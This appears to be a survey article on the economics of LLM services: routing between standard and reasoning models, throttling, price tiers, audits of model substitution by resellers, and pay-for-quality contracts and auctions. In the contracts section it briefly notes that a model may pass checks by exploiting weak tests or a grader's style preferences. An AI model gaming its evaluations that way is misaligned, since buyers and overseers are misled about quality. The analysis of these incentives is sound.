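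The provider has a standard model (model 1) and a reasoning model (model 2). Each attempt costs the provider c in computing, makes the user wait t, and succeeds with probability p. All three are higher for the reasoning model (c1 < c2, t1 < t2 and p1 < p2). A solved task is worth V to the user. If the user abandons a task, the provider loses P in expected future revenue, because the subscriber may cancel.

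The provider moves first, choosing a model for the first attempt and, if that is the standard model, a probability of escalating to the reasoning model after each failure. The user, who knows this policy, then chooses how likely they are to give up rather than ask again after a failed attempt.

The user's decision depends on the net value of an attempt:

net value = V × p − t

Mahmood assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the net value of the next one. A user with access to only one model therefore either keeps asking until it succeeds or gives up after the first failure. With two models, there are four cases:

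| Models with positive net value | What the user does after a failure | Cheapest policy for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Always asks again | Use the model with the lower c/p |
| Neither | Gives up | Use the reasoning model if P is above (c2 − c1)/(p2 − p1), otherwise the standard one |
| Only the reasoning model | Stays if escalation is likely enough | If P is low, use the standard model alone. If P is high, use the reasoning model or escalate just often enough to keep the user |
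| Only the standard model | Stays if escalation is unlikely enough | Use the standard model alone if its c/p is below both P and the reasoning model's c/p. Otherwise it depends on P |

In the second row, (c2 − c1)/(p2 − p1) is what the provider pays for each extra success. The reasoning model is worth using only if that amount is less than the cost of an abandoned task.

The case in the third row can turn out badly for the user. Suppose a solved task is worth $1 to the user. Each attempt with the standard model costs the provider 10 cents, takes 30 cents' worth of the user's time and succeeds 20% of the time. Each attempt with the reasoning model costs the provider 60 cents, takes 48 cents' worth of the user's time and succeeds 80% of the time. On average, the user loses 10 cents on another standard attempt but gains 40 cents by switching to the reasoning model and using it until the task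 is solved. The user will therefore keep trying if the chance of being switched to the reasoning model is at least 20%, since at 20% the expected gain (0.2 × 40 cents) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 10 cents).

If an abandoned task costs the provider more than about 64 cents, the provider's cheapest policy is to escalate exactly 20% of failures. The user then has an expected loss of 10 cents, which is no better than giving up after the first failure. Going straight to the reasoning model would give the user a gain of 40 cents but cost the provider 75 cents instead of 61.

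In the fourth row, the provider can use escalation to deter users from continuing. When P is low enough, the provider's cheapest policy is to start with the standard model and make escalation to the slow reasoning model very likely. The user gives up after the first failure to avoid the wait, so the provider never has to run the reasoning model.

### Where the provider and the user disagree

The simplest conflict arises when both models have positive net value. The user keeps asking until an attempt succeeds, so a solved task costs the provider c/p, the cost-of-pass. The user loses t/p to waiting, which leaves a utility of V − t/p. The provider therefore wants the model with the lower c/p, and the user wants the one with the lower t/p.

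Mahmood's Proposition 1 gives the condition for agreement in a different form. The two sides agree when c1/p1 − c2/p2 has the same sign as ξ2/p2 − ξ1/p1, where ξ is net value. Since ξ/p = V − t/p, V cancels and the second difference is t1/p1 − t2/p2. The two sides therefore agree exactly when the same model has both the lower c/p and the lower t/p.

Suppose a solved task is worth $10 and the models compare as follows:

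| | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost per attempt (c) | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Cost of waiting per attempt (t) | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| Chance of success (p) | 40% | 80% |
| Provider's cost per solved task (c/p) | $0.25 | $0.625 |
| User's cost per solved task (t/p) | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| User's utility (V − t/p) | $9.75 | $9.85 |

The reasoning model succeeds twice as often as the standard model, takes 1.2 times as long and costs five times as much. The user would prefer the reasoning model, but the provider picks the standard one, and the user loses 10 cents. This kind of conflict arises whenever the ratio of success rates lies between the ratio of delays and the ratio of costs.

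Earlier sections described cases in which a more expensive model gives worse answers. Here the more expensive model is always more accurate, but the provider and user still disagree because the provider is spending money and the user is spending time.

The provider's choice isn't necessarily wasteful. In this example it saves the provider 37.5 cents and costs the user only 10. But if the reasoning model cost 25 cents per attempt, the provider would still choose the standard model, to save just over 6 cents. The user would pay 7 cents more for the reasoning model, but can't under a flat fee.

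*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng, 2026) compares billing by use, such as charging for each token, with a fixed price per service. In its economic model, the supplier controls how much computation goes into an answer. Billing by use would let customers pay for more computation, but it can encourage suppliers to generate too much. A fixed price can lead suppliers to hold back computation that would have been worth its cost. Which pricing method is better depends on whether the extra computation is worth more than it costs.

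The loss is only 10 cents because the user recognises every wrong answer and keeps asking until one is right. A user who accepts the first answer without noticing mistakes gets V × p − t, which is $3.90 with the standard model and $7.88 with the reasoning model, a loss of $3.98. The provider sees no failures or abandoned tasks, so it has no reason to pay for the reasoning model.

### When a better and cheaper model helps

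Suppose a new model costs less per attempt than the standard one and succeeds more often. Its c/p is lower, so the provider prefers it as long as both models have positive net value. The user agrees only if it isn't too slow. If each attempt costs 5 cents, succeeds 80% of the time and takes 30 cents' worth of waiting, the user's cost per solved task is 37.5 cents, compared with 25 cents for the standard model, so the user prefers the standard model even though it is less accurate.

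If the new model is also at least as fast, both usually prefer it. There is an exception when abandoned tasks cost the provider very little. Suppose a solved task is worth $1 and each model takes 30 cents' worth of waiting. The old model costs 50 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, while the new one costs 45 cents and succeeds 80% of the time.

With the new model, the user keeps asking until it succeeds, which costs the provider 56 cents on average. With the old model, the user gives up after the first failure, which costs the provider 50 cents, plus P in the 80% of cases where the task fails. If P is below about 8 cents, the provider saves money by using the old model, even though it is more expensive and worse, because users give up on it sooner. This can't happen if P is at least c/p for the new model.

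### Throttling

A provider could also make users give up sooner by slowing its models down (*throttling*). Mahmood shows that when P is no higher than the lower of the two models' c/p, the provider never loses by making them so slow that their net value turns negative. Users then stop after one failure. For a single model, the provider's cost falls from c/p to c + P × (1 − p), a saving of

(1 − p) × (c/p − P)

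Suppose a subscriber is worth $200 in future revenue and each abandoned task raises the chance that they cancel by 0.1 percentage points, so P is 20 cents. Suppose also that they use the standard model from the $10 example for a task worth only $1. Slowing the model until each attempt costs the user 41 cents instead of 10 makes the net value slightly negative. This reduces the provider's cost by 3 cents, from 25 cents to 22, and the user's utility by 76 cents, from 75 cents to −1 cent.

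Throttling has to be more severe to make users give up on valuable tasks. For the $10 task, the waiting cost would have to rise from 10 cents to more than $4.

This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any provider does it. Slow answers alone wouldn't show it either, since a busy service also slows down. The incentive depends on a subscription price that the provider can't raise and on users who rarely cancel. Mahmood suggests providers could offer guarantees or let users choose the model.

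Competition also helps if switching is easy. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) models a marketplace in which providers set prices and users divide their requests among them. Users weigh price, delay and congestion against how much they value each service, so a provider that slows down loses traffic. The fitted model explains about 90% of the variation in traffic on OpenRouter. The fit may be close partly because the perceived value of each service is estimated from the traffic itself.

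### Assumptions that affect the results

The assumption of independent attempts is probably the most important. Suppose that in the $10 example the standard model always solves the same 40% of tasks, and the reasoning model solves those and another 40%. Sending every task to the reasoning model costs 50 cents per task. Trying the standard model first and escalating every failure also solves 80% of tasks, but costs 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 cents per task. Escalating is also cheaper than using the standard model alone if an abandoned task costs the provider more than 75 cents.

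Mahmood's conclusion that escalation is rarely worthwhile may not hold for real models, because a first failure is useful information about how hard the task is. The game allows success rates to vary by task, but only if the provider can estimate them before the first attempt.

Users also know less than they do in the game. An app may show which model answered, but it usually doesn't disclose the chance of escalation or the models' success rates. Mahmood notes that users would have to estimate these from past experience. A user who overestimates the chance of escalation may keep asking a model that isn't worth the wait.

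Users in the game also cannot leave before the first attempt. A real user would eventually learn not to ask when neither model has positive net value. The provider would then spend nothing on that task, but the user may later cancel their subscription.

### Price menus

Providers can also sell several tiers and let users choose among them. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the most profitable menu for a single seller that doesn't know how much each user values good answers.

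Suppose half of the users value each unit of quality at $4 a month and the other half at $6. A tier with quality q costs the seller q²/2 dollars per user, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the seller could tell the two types apart, it would sell 4 units to low-value users for $16 and 6 units to high-value users for $36. When it can't, high-value users buy the $16 tier, which is worth $24 to them, and come out $8 ahead. To keep them in the premium tier, the seller has to offer the same gain by cutting the premium price to $28.

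The seller can earn more by making the basic tier worse. If that tier offers only 2 units for $8, high-value users gain just $4 from choosing it, so the seller can raise the premium price to $32. Average profit per user rises from $9 to $10, even though low-value users would have paid more for the units they lost than those units cost to serve.

In general, the seller designs the basic tier as if a low-value user's valuation were

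w_L − (f_H/f_L) × (w_H − w_L)

where w_L and w_H are the two valuations and f_L and f_H are the shares of each type. Here that is 4 − 1 × 2 = 2. If high-value users made up two-thirds of the market it would be zero, and the seller would drop the basic tier. The premium tier keeps its full 6 units in either case.

Real users differ in which tasks they value, not just in how much. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about diminishing returns, a single number can summarise each user's demand. If the user has a share s of all possible tasks and values each at w, that number is

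w × s^(1 − α − β)

where α and β measure how strongly input and output tokens improve quality. With α + β = 0.5, a user who values a quarter of the tasks at $10 each has the same index as one who values all of them at $5. Both would use the same total number of tokens if the seller provided the efficient amount.

### When the higher tier is no better

This sorting depends on extra tokens improving the answers and on everyone knowing by how much. The premium tier costs $24 more than the basic one, which is exactly what four extra units of quality are worth to a high-value user. If the premium tier provides only 3 units on that user's tasks, one more than the basic tier, the upgrade is worth $6 and the user buys the basic tier. The seller then earns $6 from that user instead of $14.

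The tiers now separate users by whether their tasks benefit from the premium model, rather than by how much they value good answers. A law firm with a great deal at stake may therefore reasonably choose the basic tier if its tasks don't benefit. Users who can't judge the difference may still buy premium because it costs more. If its answers are no better on their work, they pay $32 for something worth $12 to them.

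A budget can work better than a fixed tier for someone with varied tasks. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (revised March 2026) finds that in the best contract, the buyer commits to spending a set amount and divides it among token types at the seller's marginal cost. If the budget covers several models, the buyer can save the expensive one for tasks where it helps.

A seller can also charge more for speed without offering a more accurate model. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) find that when a seller offers tiers with different hardware speeds, users sort themselves by how much they mind waiting. In their calculations for Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, two speed tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a $500-a-month plan, introduced in September, that gives access to a faster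 version of GPT-6 Astra in the company's work and coding tools.

### Automatic routers in practice

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of routing by a provider. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router decided when a question needed deeper reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the router had been broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Altman promised to change how the router chose a model, make it clearer which model was answering, and bring back older models. The models themselves hadn't changed, so the incident shows how much output quality can depend on the router.

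On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* emphasises that people expect faster answers to be better, although with AI slower answers are often better.

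Both explanations fit Mahmood's game. The provider loses no subscription revenue when a free user leaves, so P may be low, which favours the cheaper model. But if free users mostly ask casual questions and dislike waiting, the reasoning model may have negative net value for them, and they would choose the quick model too. We can't tell from the change alone which explanation is right.

Paid users kept more control, and by June 2026 they could turn automatic switching on or off, according to OpenAI. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers to set how much the model reasons, and a button for free users to request more reasoning. Free users also got a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's responses contained factual errors about 62% less often than those of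 GPT-5.5 Instant. If Luna is also cheaper to run and no slower, both OpenAI and its free users gained from the change.

Letting subscribers choose creates the opposite problem, because they don't pay the serving cost. In the $10 example, the user picks the reasoning model, which saves them 10 cents and costs the provider an extra 37.5 cents. Usage limits reduce this extra cost, and can still let the provider choose the model for its heaviest users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers on the $200 plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically switch to GPT-5.6 at medium effort.

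Automatic model choice has also returned for agents. OpenAI's Dots, which carry out ongoing tasks for users, ran on GPT-6 Astra when they launched in September. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra in November and had Dots choose a model for each task. An OpenAI employee said Terra was faster and would help the company offer Dots to more people, which suggests serving capacity was part of the reason for the change.

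Dots work in the background, so their users have less reason to mind a slow model, while OpenAI still pays for every token. There seem to be no public figures on how often Dots or the earlier ChatGPT router chose each model, or on how good the answers were. Without these figures, outsiders can't measure how much users lose when the provider chooses.

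## Contracts for buyers who cannot see which model answered

Subscribers often let the provider choose the model. Buyers who pay by the token for a named model usually can't check that the provider ran it. Economists call it *moral hazard* when a buyer pays for a costly action that only the seller can observe. The buyer can test which model is answering, or pay only for good answers. Most proposed contracts that pay for good answers assume that a more expensive model gives better ones, which is often false.

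### How payment per token rewards substitution and waste

Suppose a buyer pays 4 cents per answer for a model that costs the provider 3 cents to run. The provider earns 1 cent, but it would earn 3 if it secretly ran a model that costs 1 cent, because the payment doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a provider could do this for only some requests, and that buyers would tend to blame the bad answers on the randomness of text generation. They estimate that the electricity for a million tokens costs 64 cents with Llama 2 70B and 18 cents with the 7B version, so a provider that swapped one for the other would save 46 cents while charging the same price.

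Payment per token also rewards unnecessary work. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies this for majority voting, where the provider keeps running the model until one answer is far enough ahead and the buyer pays for every attempt. Even if the provider publishes its stopping rule and discloses all the attempts, the buyer can't be sure that the question needed them.

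In simulations with three small open models, Qiu and colleagues estimated how many extra attempts a dishonest provider could charge for without failing a statistical audit of a single question. On school maths and graduate-level science questions, the median was zero. On AIME, the maths competition, the median was 3 to 5 but the average was 70 to 101. At one cent per attempt, a provider could overbill by up to 5 cents on the typical AIME problem and by many dollars on a few. Hard questions leave the most room for overbilling because the model's answers disagree, so more attempts seem justified. Auditors could make repeated overbilling harder to hide by pooling evidence across many questions. The simulations give no evidence that any provider actually overbills this way.

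### How well audits detect substitution

Some unofficial resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team used patterns in the output to check the identity of 24 models sold by three of the services. Eleven failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

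A low score alone doesn't prove substitution, since an unstable service can also give bad answers. Zhang and colleagues treat a case as likely substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they call even that supporting evidence, not proof. They don't extend the result to the other 14 services. Because they used the official providers as the baseline, they couldn't detect substitution by those providers.

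How well an audit detects a substituted model depends on what the auditor can compare the provider's answers with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the auditor run a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the provider and ranks it among many answers from the copy. If both models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test detected substitutions better than earlier tests with the same number of queries, but it works only for models whose weights are public. A buyer of a closed model from its own developer cannot use it because they have no independent copy.

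Tests that use only the text of the answers can usually tell two very different models apart. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds that these tests are much worse at detecting subtle changes, such as storing the same model's parameters with less precision. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give stronger evidence, where providers disclose them. Secure hardware could in principle certify which model ran, but providers would have to adopt it.

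More recent text-only tests can also detect partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a tool that prompts a service for random numbers or strings and checks the replies for each model's characteristic biases. For pairs of models that differed enough to test, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services.

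Those rates leave some doubt about any single accusation. If 100 of 1,000 services used a substitute model for 30% of their traffic, IRIS would flag about 85 of them and about 15 honest services. If only 10 did so, it would flag 8 or 9 of them and about 17 honest services. IRIS may also correctly detect a difference that is harmless. When it compared hosts that offered the same open model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, apparently because the hosts used different numerical precision or software.

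### Paying for answers that pass

A buyer who can't see which model answered can still make the better model more profitable for the provider to run. Saig and colleagues propose that the buyer announce in advance how much it will pay for each score an answer could get. The provider then picks a model and answers, and an automated grader scores the result. The grader can be a set of tests for code, or another language model for other text. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer can't fine the provider for a bad answer.

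The provider will run the expensive model if doing so is at least as profitable as running the cheap one. With a bonus b for each answer that passes and nothing for a failure, this *incentive constraint* is

b × p_H − c_H ≥ b × p_L − c_L

where p is the chance of passing, c is the serving cost, and H and L stand for the expensive and the cheap model. Rearranging gives the smallest bonus that works:

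b = (c_H − c_L) / (p_H − p_L)

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per answer and passes 50% of the time, while the expensive one costs 3 cents and passes 80% of the time. The bonus per passing answer has to be at least 6.67 cents, which is the 2-cent difference in cost divided by the 0.3 difference in pass rate. With a 6.67-cent bonus, the provider earns 2.33 cents per answer on average with either model, and a slightly larger bonus makes the expensive one more profitable.

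The buyer pays the 6.67-cent bonus on 80% of answers, an average of 5.33 cents per answer, for a model that costs 3 cents to run. The buyer pays the extra 2.33 cents because it cannot see which model answered. A 2-cent bonus is enough to cover the cost of the cheap model. If a passing answer is worth V cents, the buyer gains an average of 0.5V − 1 cents per answer with the cheap model and 0.8V − 5.33 with the expensive one, so the larger bonus is worth paying only if V is above 14.4. A buyer who could see the model and pay only its cost would choose the expensive one whenever V was above 6.67.

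The bonus grows quickly as the gap in pass rates narrows. If the expensive model passes only 55% of the time, the bonus must be 2/0.05 = 40 cents, which averages 22 cents per answer. If it passes 50% of the time or less, no bonus works, because the provider would spend 2 cents more to earn the same average payment or less.

### Contracts as statistical tests

With more than two possible scores, the buyer has to decide which ones to reward. A *min-pay* contract has the lowest average payment that still gets the provider to use the chosen model. A *min-budget* contract has the lowest maximum payment, which matters to a buyer who must set money aside in advance.

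Suppose the grader in the example divides passing answers into good and excellent. The cheap model is excellent 20% of the time and good 30% of the time, and the expensive one is excellent 40% of the time and good 40% of the time. These are the two best contracts:

| | Min-budget: pay for good or excellent | Min-pay: pay only for excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment, expensive model | 80% | 40% |
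| Chance of payment, cheap model | 50% | 20% |
| Bonus | 6.67¢ | 10.00¢ |
| Average payment | 5.33¢ | 4.00¢ |

The min-pay contract is cheaper on average because an excellent answer is stronger evidence that the provider used the expensive model. It is also riskier for the provider, which usually earns nothing for running that model.

Saig and colleagues show that choosing which scores to pay for is equivalent to designing a statistical test of which model wrote the answer. Let TP be the chance that the expensive model's answer earns the bonus (a true positive) and FP the chance that the cheap model's answer does (a false positive). If the costs differ by d, then

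maximum payment = d / (TP − FP)

average payment = d / (1 − FP/TP)

The min-budget contract therefore uses the test with the largest TP − FP, and the min-pay contract uses the test with the smallest FP/TP. If several cheaper models exist, FP is the value for the one hardest to tell from the target.

Buyers rarely know a provider's costs. They can still write a *cost-robust* contract if they know an upper limit on the cost gap between the chosen model and the cheapest alternative. The contract must work even if every alternative is that cheap. If the example also includes a middle model that costs 2 cents and passes 60% of the time, a buyer who knows the costs can still offer 6.67 cents. A buyer who knows only that costs differ by at most 2 cents must allow for the middle model costing 1 cent, and so must offer 2/0.2 = 10 cents.

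### What the contracts cost on real scores

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for Llama 2 and its coding version, Code Llama, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each contract was designed to get the seller to use the largest model. On two sets of programming problems, a buyer who did not know the seller's costs had to pay about 15% more than one who did. That figure depends heavily on the models' costs. The researchers prove that not knowing the costs can multiply the payment by at most the largest cost gap between the model the buyer wants and a cheaper one, divided by the smallest such gap. Here that is 46 cents divided by 40, or about 1.15. If the 13B model had cost 60 cents per million tokens instead of 24, the limit would have been more than elevenfold.

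The contracts cost more on the easier set of problems because the larger model's lead was smaller there, which made it harder to distinguish from the others. Harder tests can therefore make contracts cheaper if they separate the models better.

In another experiment, GPT-4 graded answers to 80 conversational questions from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never pay less for a better score, the cost-robust min-pay contract averaged $4.82 per million tokens, more than seven times the 70B model's electricity cost. The published payments imply that the 70B model earned the bonus on about 39% of its answers and the closest smaller model on about 36%, so the bonus had to be large to make the 70B model worth using. The min-budget version averaged $5.48 but never paid more than $6.63. Saig and colleagues report that not knowing the costs raised this maximum by 1.7%, but in their own figures it rose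 from $6.16 to $6.63, or 7.6%.

Grading also costs money, especially when people do it. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) have the buyer look at a free signal first and pay for a careful check only when it is worthwhile. They tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, using answer length as the free signal. The best contract checks only short answers. It pays 47 cents for a short answer that beats a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and 3 cents for any long answer. If a winning answer is worth $2, the buyer gains $1.00 per question, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt.

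### When a cheaper model passes more often

Suppose the cheap model (1 cent, 50%) and the expensive one (3 cents, 80%) from the earlier example are joined by a new model that costs 2 cents and passes 90% of the time. No bonus can make the seller choose the expensive model, because the new one earns more and costs less. The buyer has no reason to want the expensive model either, unless the contract requires it by name.

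| What the buyer pays for | Model the provider runs | Pass rate | Average payment | Payment per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expensive model, verified, at 3¢ an answer | Expensive | 80% | 3.00¢ | 3.75¢ |
| The expensive model, unverified, at 3¢ an answer | Cheap | 50% | 3.00¢ | 6.00¢ |
| Passing answers, at the old bonus of 6.67¢ | New | 90% | 6.00¢ | 6.67¢ |
| Passing answers, at a new bonus of 2.50¢ | New | 90% | 2.25¢ | 2.50¢ |

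In the first row, a perfect audit only guarantees that the buyer gets the worse model. In the second row, a provider that breaks the contract runs the cheap model instead of the new one, because it earns nothing extra for quality. Under either bonus, the provider switches to the new model even if the buyer has never heard of it.

At the old bonus, however, the provider keeps the savings. Its profit rises from 2.33 to 4 cents per answer, and the buyer still pays the same for each passing answer. To benefit, the buyer has to learn that a lower bonus would be enough, or get providers to compete. The smallest bonus that makes the new model as profitable as the cheap one is (2 − 1)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.50 cents.

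The new model's advantage is also real only if the check measures quality accurately. If the model passes more often because it exploits weak tests or a grader favors its style, the contract will lead to wider use of a worse model. A buyer who names a model avoids that risk but has to know which model is best.

### Contracts that also affect how long the model reasons

A provider chooses how many tokens to spend as well as which model to run. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, published in August, model both choices. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x and levels off at a ceiling M:

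q = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

where k measures how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. Under a *linear contract*, the provider receives a share α of the value of the work and pays for the tokens. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 unit and a token costs c units, the provider's profit is α × q − c × x. It keeps adding tokens until the next one costs more than it earns, which happens at

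x = ln(α/τ) / k, where τ = c / (M × k)

If the share is below τ, the provider does no work. Just above τ, the provider uses a few tokens, and it uses more as the share increases. For reasoning models, the study adds a fixed number of tokens that a model uses before it gets anything right.

With two models, there is often a *switching threshold*, a share at which the provider changes from the cheaper model to the more capable one. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on competition maths problems, and assumed that the larger model costs four times as much per token. The fitted curves imply these outcomes:

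| Provider's share | Model it runs | Tokens | Accuracy | Value left to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1B | 509 | 43% | 37 |
| 37% | 3B | 592 | 70% | 45 |

The buyer gives up a much larger share in the second row but still ends up better off. The threshold is 36.7%, so a smaller share would get only the 1B model. If the buyer could require the 3B model, the best share would be about 23% and would leave the buyer with 49 units. The buyer therefore loses about 4 of those 49 units by not being able to see the model.

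Sreenivas and Larson then had a simple learning algorithm play the provider. The algorithm was not given the fitted curves, but they had chosen its inputs to match the form of their profit formula. For this pair the learned threshold was 40.9%, and most of the other learned thresholds were within about 15% of the prediction. A second algorithm, playing the buyer, learned to offer a share close to the best one.

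The experiments show that the two sides can find the predicted contract, but they don't show what real contracts would look like. The researchers chose the token costs themselves, mostly to produce a switch between models. They also estimated accuracy at each token limit from one run per question, by counting the correct answers finished within the limit. Accuracy measured this way can never fall as the limit rises, so the method can't detect when longer reasoning makes answers worse.

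### A reward scheme for decentralised inference

In a decentralised network, independent computers run models for strangers, and users have little reason to trust any of them. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, pay each computer according to the quality of its output and the time it takes. "PoQ" stands for proof of quality. The reward is

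reward = a × quality − b × cost

where quality is the average score from one to three small grading models, cost is the average response time on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b are weights. Since the owner of the computer already pays to run it, the deduction makes most sense as a charge for keeping the user waiting.

The team tested five small models on 400 questions and summaries, then simulated 5,000 rounds of payment:

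| Model | Parameters | Seconds per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 1.47 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 2.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 billion | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.0 billion | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 2.41 | 0.13 |

By Tian and colleagues' own parameter counts, Phi-3-mini is the largest model, and it was the slowest and earned the least reward. This contradicts their conclusion that the two largest models, which they identify as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, were both the best and the most efficient. The larger model earned more reward in five of the ten pairs of models and less in the other five, so Kendall's tau between size and reward is zero.

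The slow models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2, may not be as bad as their rewards suggest. They scored below 1.7 out of 10 on word overlap with a reference answer, while Llama 3.2 scored just over 5.3. But a GPT model that graded a sample of the answers gave the two models between 7.6 and 8.6, and Llama 3.2 about 9.0. Word overlap penalises long answers, which also take more time, so the two models probably scored low more because their answers were long than because they were wrong.

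The graders are a bigger problem because the scheme pays them for speed and for agreeing with one another, not for being right. One grader tended to prefer answers that were worse by word overlap (its scores had a correlation of −0.24 with that measure), yet it earned 0.83, almost as much as the best grader's 0.86. The graders also compared each answer with a reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have. The simulation assumed that everyone was honest.

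### Which results depend on cost tracking quality

| Scheme | Where it assumes that higher cost means higher quality | What remains true without the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Saig and colleagues, 2024 | Costs "reflect the inherent quality" of the models, and the buyer wants the most expensive | The incentive constraint, for whichever model the buyer wants |
| Saig and colleagues, 2026 | Higher scores are relatively more likely from more expensive models | The contract still works, but the best one can be very hard to compute |
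| Sreenivas and Larson | The model with the higher ceiling costs more per token | The provider never uses a dominated model |
| Tian and colleagues | Nowhere in the reward formula | The whole formula, if the graders are accurate |

Even when the buyer cannot see which model answered, a bonus for passing answers never makes a Pareto-dominated model the provider's best choice. The provider's expected profit is b × p − c, where b is the bonus, p is the model's pass rate and c is its cost, so a model that passes at least as often and costs less is more profitable at any bonus. If answers are scored on a finer scale than pass or fail, the same holds as long as pay never falls as the score rises and the cheaper model is at least as likely to reach every score. Sreenivas and Larson prove a similar result for linear contracts, where one model dominates another if its ceiling M is at least as high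 and its τ is at least as low. Because τ depends on both token price and how fast a model reaches its ceiling, a model with expensive tokens can dominate one with cheap tokens. In one of their pairs, Gemma 4 E4B cost 50% more per token than a small DeepSeek model, but the provider used Gemma at every share that made work worthwhile.

A provider may never choose some models, whatever the bonus, even though no other model dominates them. The middle model, which costs 2 cents and passes 60% of the time, needs a bonus of at least 10 cents to beat the cheap model (1 cent, 50%) and at most 5 cents to beat the expensive one (3 cents, 80%), so no bonus works. A buyer who wants the middle model has to name it and verify that the provider uses it.

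The cheapest contract may pay more for a lower score than for a higher one unless higher scores are relatively more likely from more expensive models. On the GPT-4 grades, allowing this cut the average payment from $4.82 to $0.92 per million tokens. But the new contract pays as much as $73.40, and the published figures imply that it pays on only about one answer in 80. Since there were just 80 questions, the contract relies on a score that the large model received only once or twice.

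The assumption fails in one case in *Adaptive Contracts*. GPT-4o mini is the cheapest of the three models but tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so length doesn't rise with cost. The researchers still found the best contract by trying every possibility, which is easy with three models and two lengths. They prove that finding the best contract is NP-hard when there are many models and scores, so no known method is fast in every case.

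Cost-robust contracts still work for whichever model has the highest pass rate, even if it isn't the most expensive, but they can be wasteful. Suppose a buyer wants the new model (2 cents, 90%) and knows only that costs differ by at most 2 cents. The contract has to allow for the possibility that the expensive model, which passes 80% of the time, costs 2 cents less than the new one. That requires a bonus of 2/0.1 = 20 cents, eight times the 2.50 cents that would be enough if the buyer knew the expensive model costs more.

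## Auctions in which providers compete on price and quality

A buyer who pays a bonus for good answers has to work out how large to make it. In an auction, competition between providers sets the price instead. The auction has to take quality into account, and several designs from 2026 do so without assuming that a more expensive model is better.

### Why the lowest price is the wrong rule

In a *reverse auction*, sellers bid for the right to serve a buyer. In a reverse second-price auction, the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid.

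Suppose three providers can answer a question at costs of 1, 2 and 3 cents. If each bids its cost, the 1-cent provider wins and receives 2 cents, the second-lowest bid. It would still receive 2 cents if it bid 1.5, and it would lose the job if it bid more than 2. The 2-cent provider could win by bidding half a cent, but it would receive only 1 cent. Every provider does best by bidding its cost, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it does.

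This rule treats all answers as equally good. Take the three models from the discussion of contracts, and suppose that a right answer is worth 20 cents:

| Model | Cost | Right answers | Average value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1¢ | 50% | 9¢ |
| New | 2¢ | 90% | 16¢ |
| Expensive | 3¢ | 80% | 13¢ |

A lowest-price auction picks the cheap model, which creates the least surplus. It also gives every provider a reason to switch to a cheaper and worse model.

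A *scoring auction* ranks bids by quality and price together:

score = V × q − price

where V is the value of a right answer and q the chance of getting one. The highest score wins, and the winner receives V × q minus the second-best score. If all three providers bid their costs, the new model wins and its provider receives 18 − 13 = 5 cents. The buyer keeps 13 cents, and the provider earns 3. The expensive model loses because its higher price doesn't count as evidence of quality.

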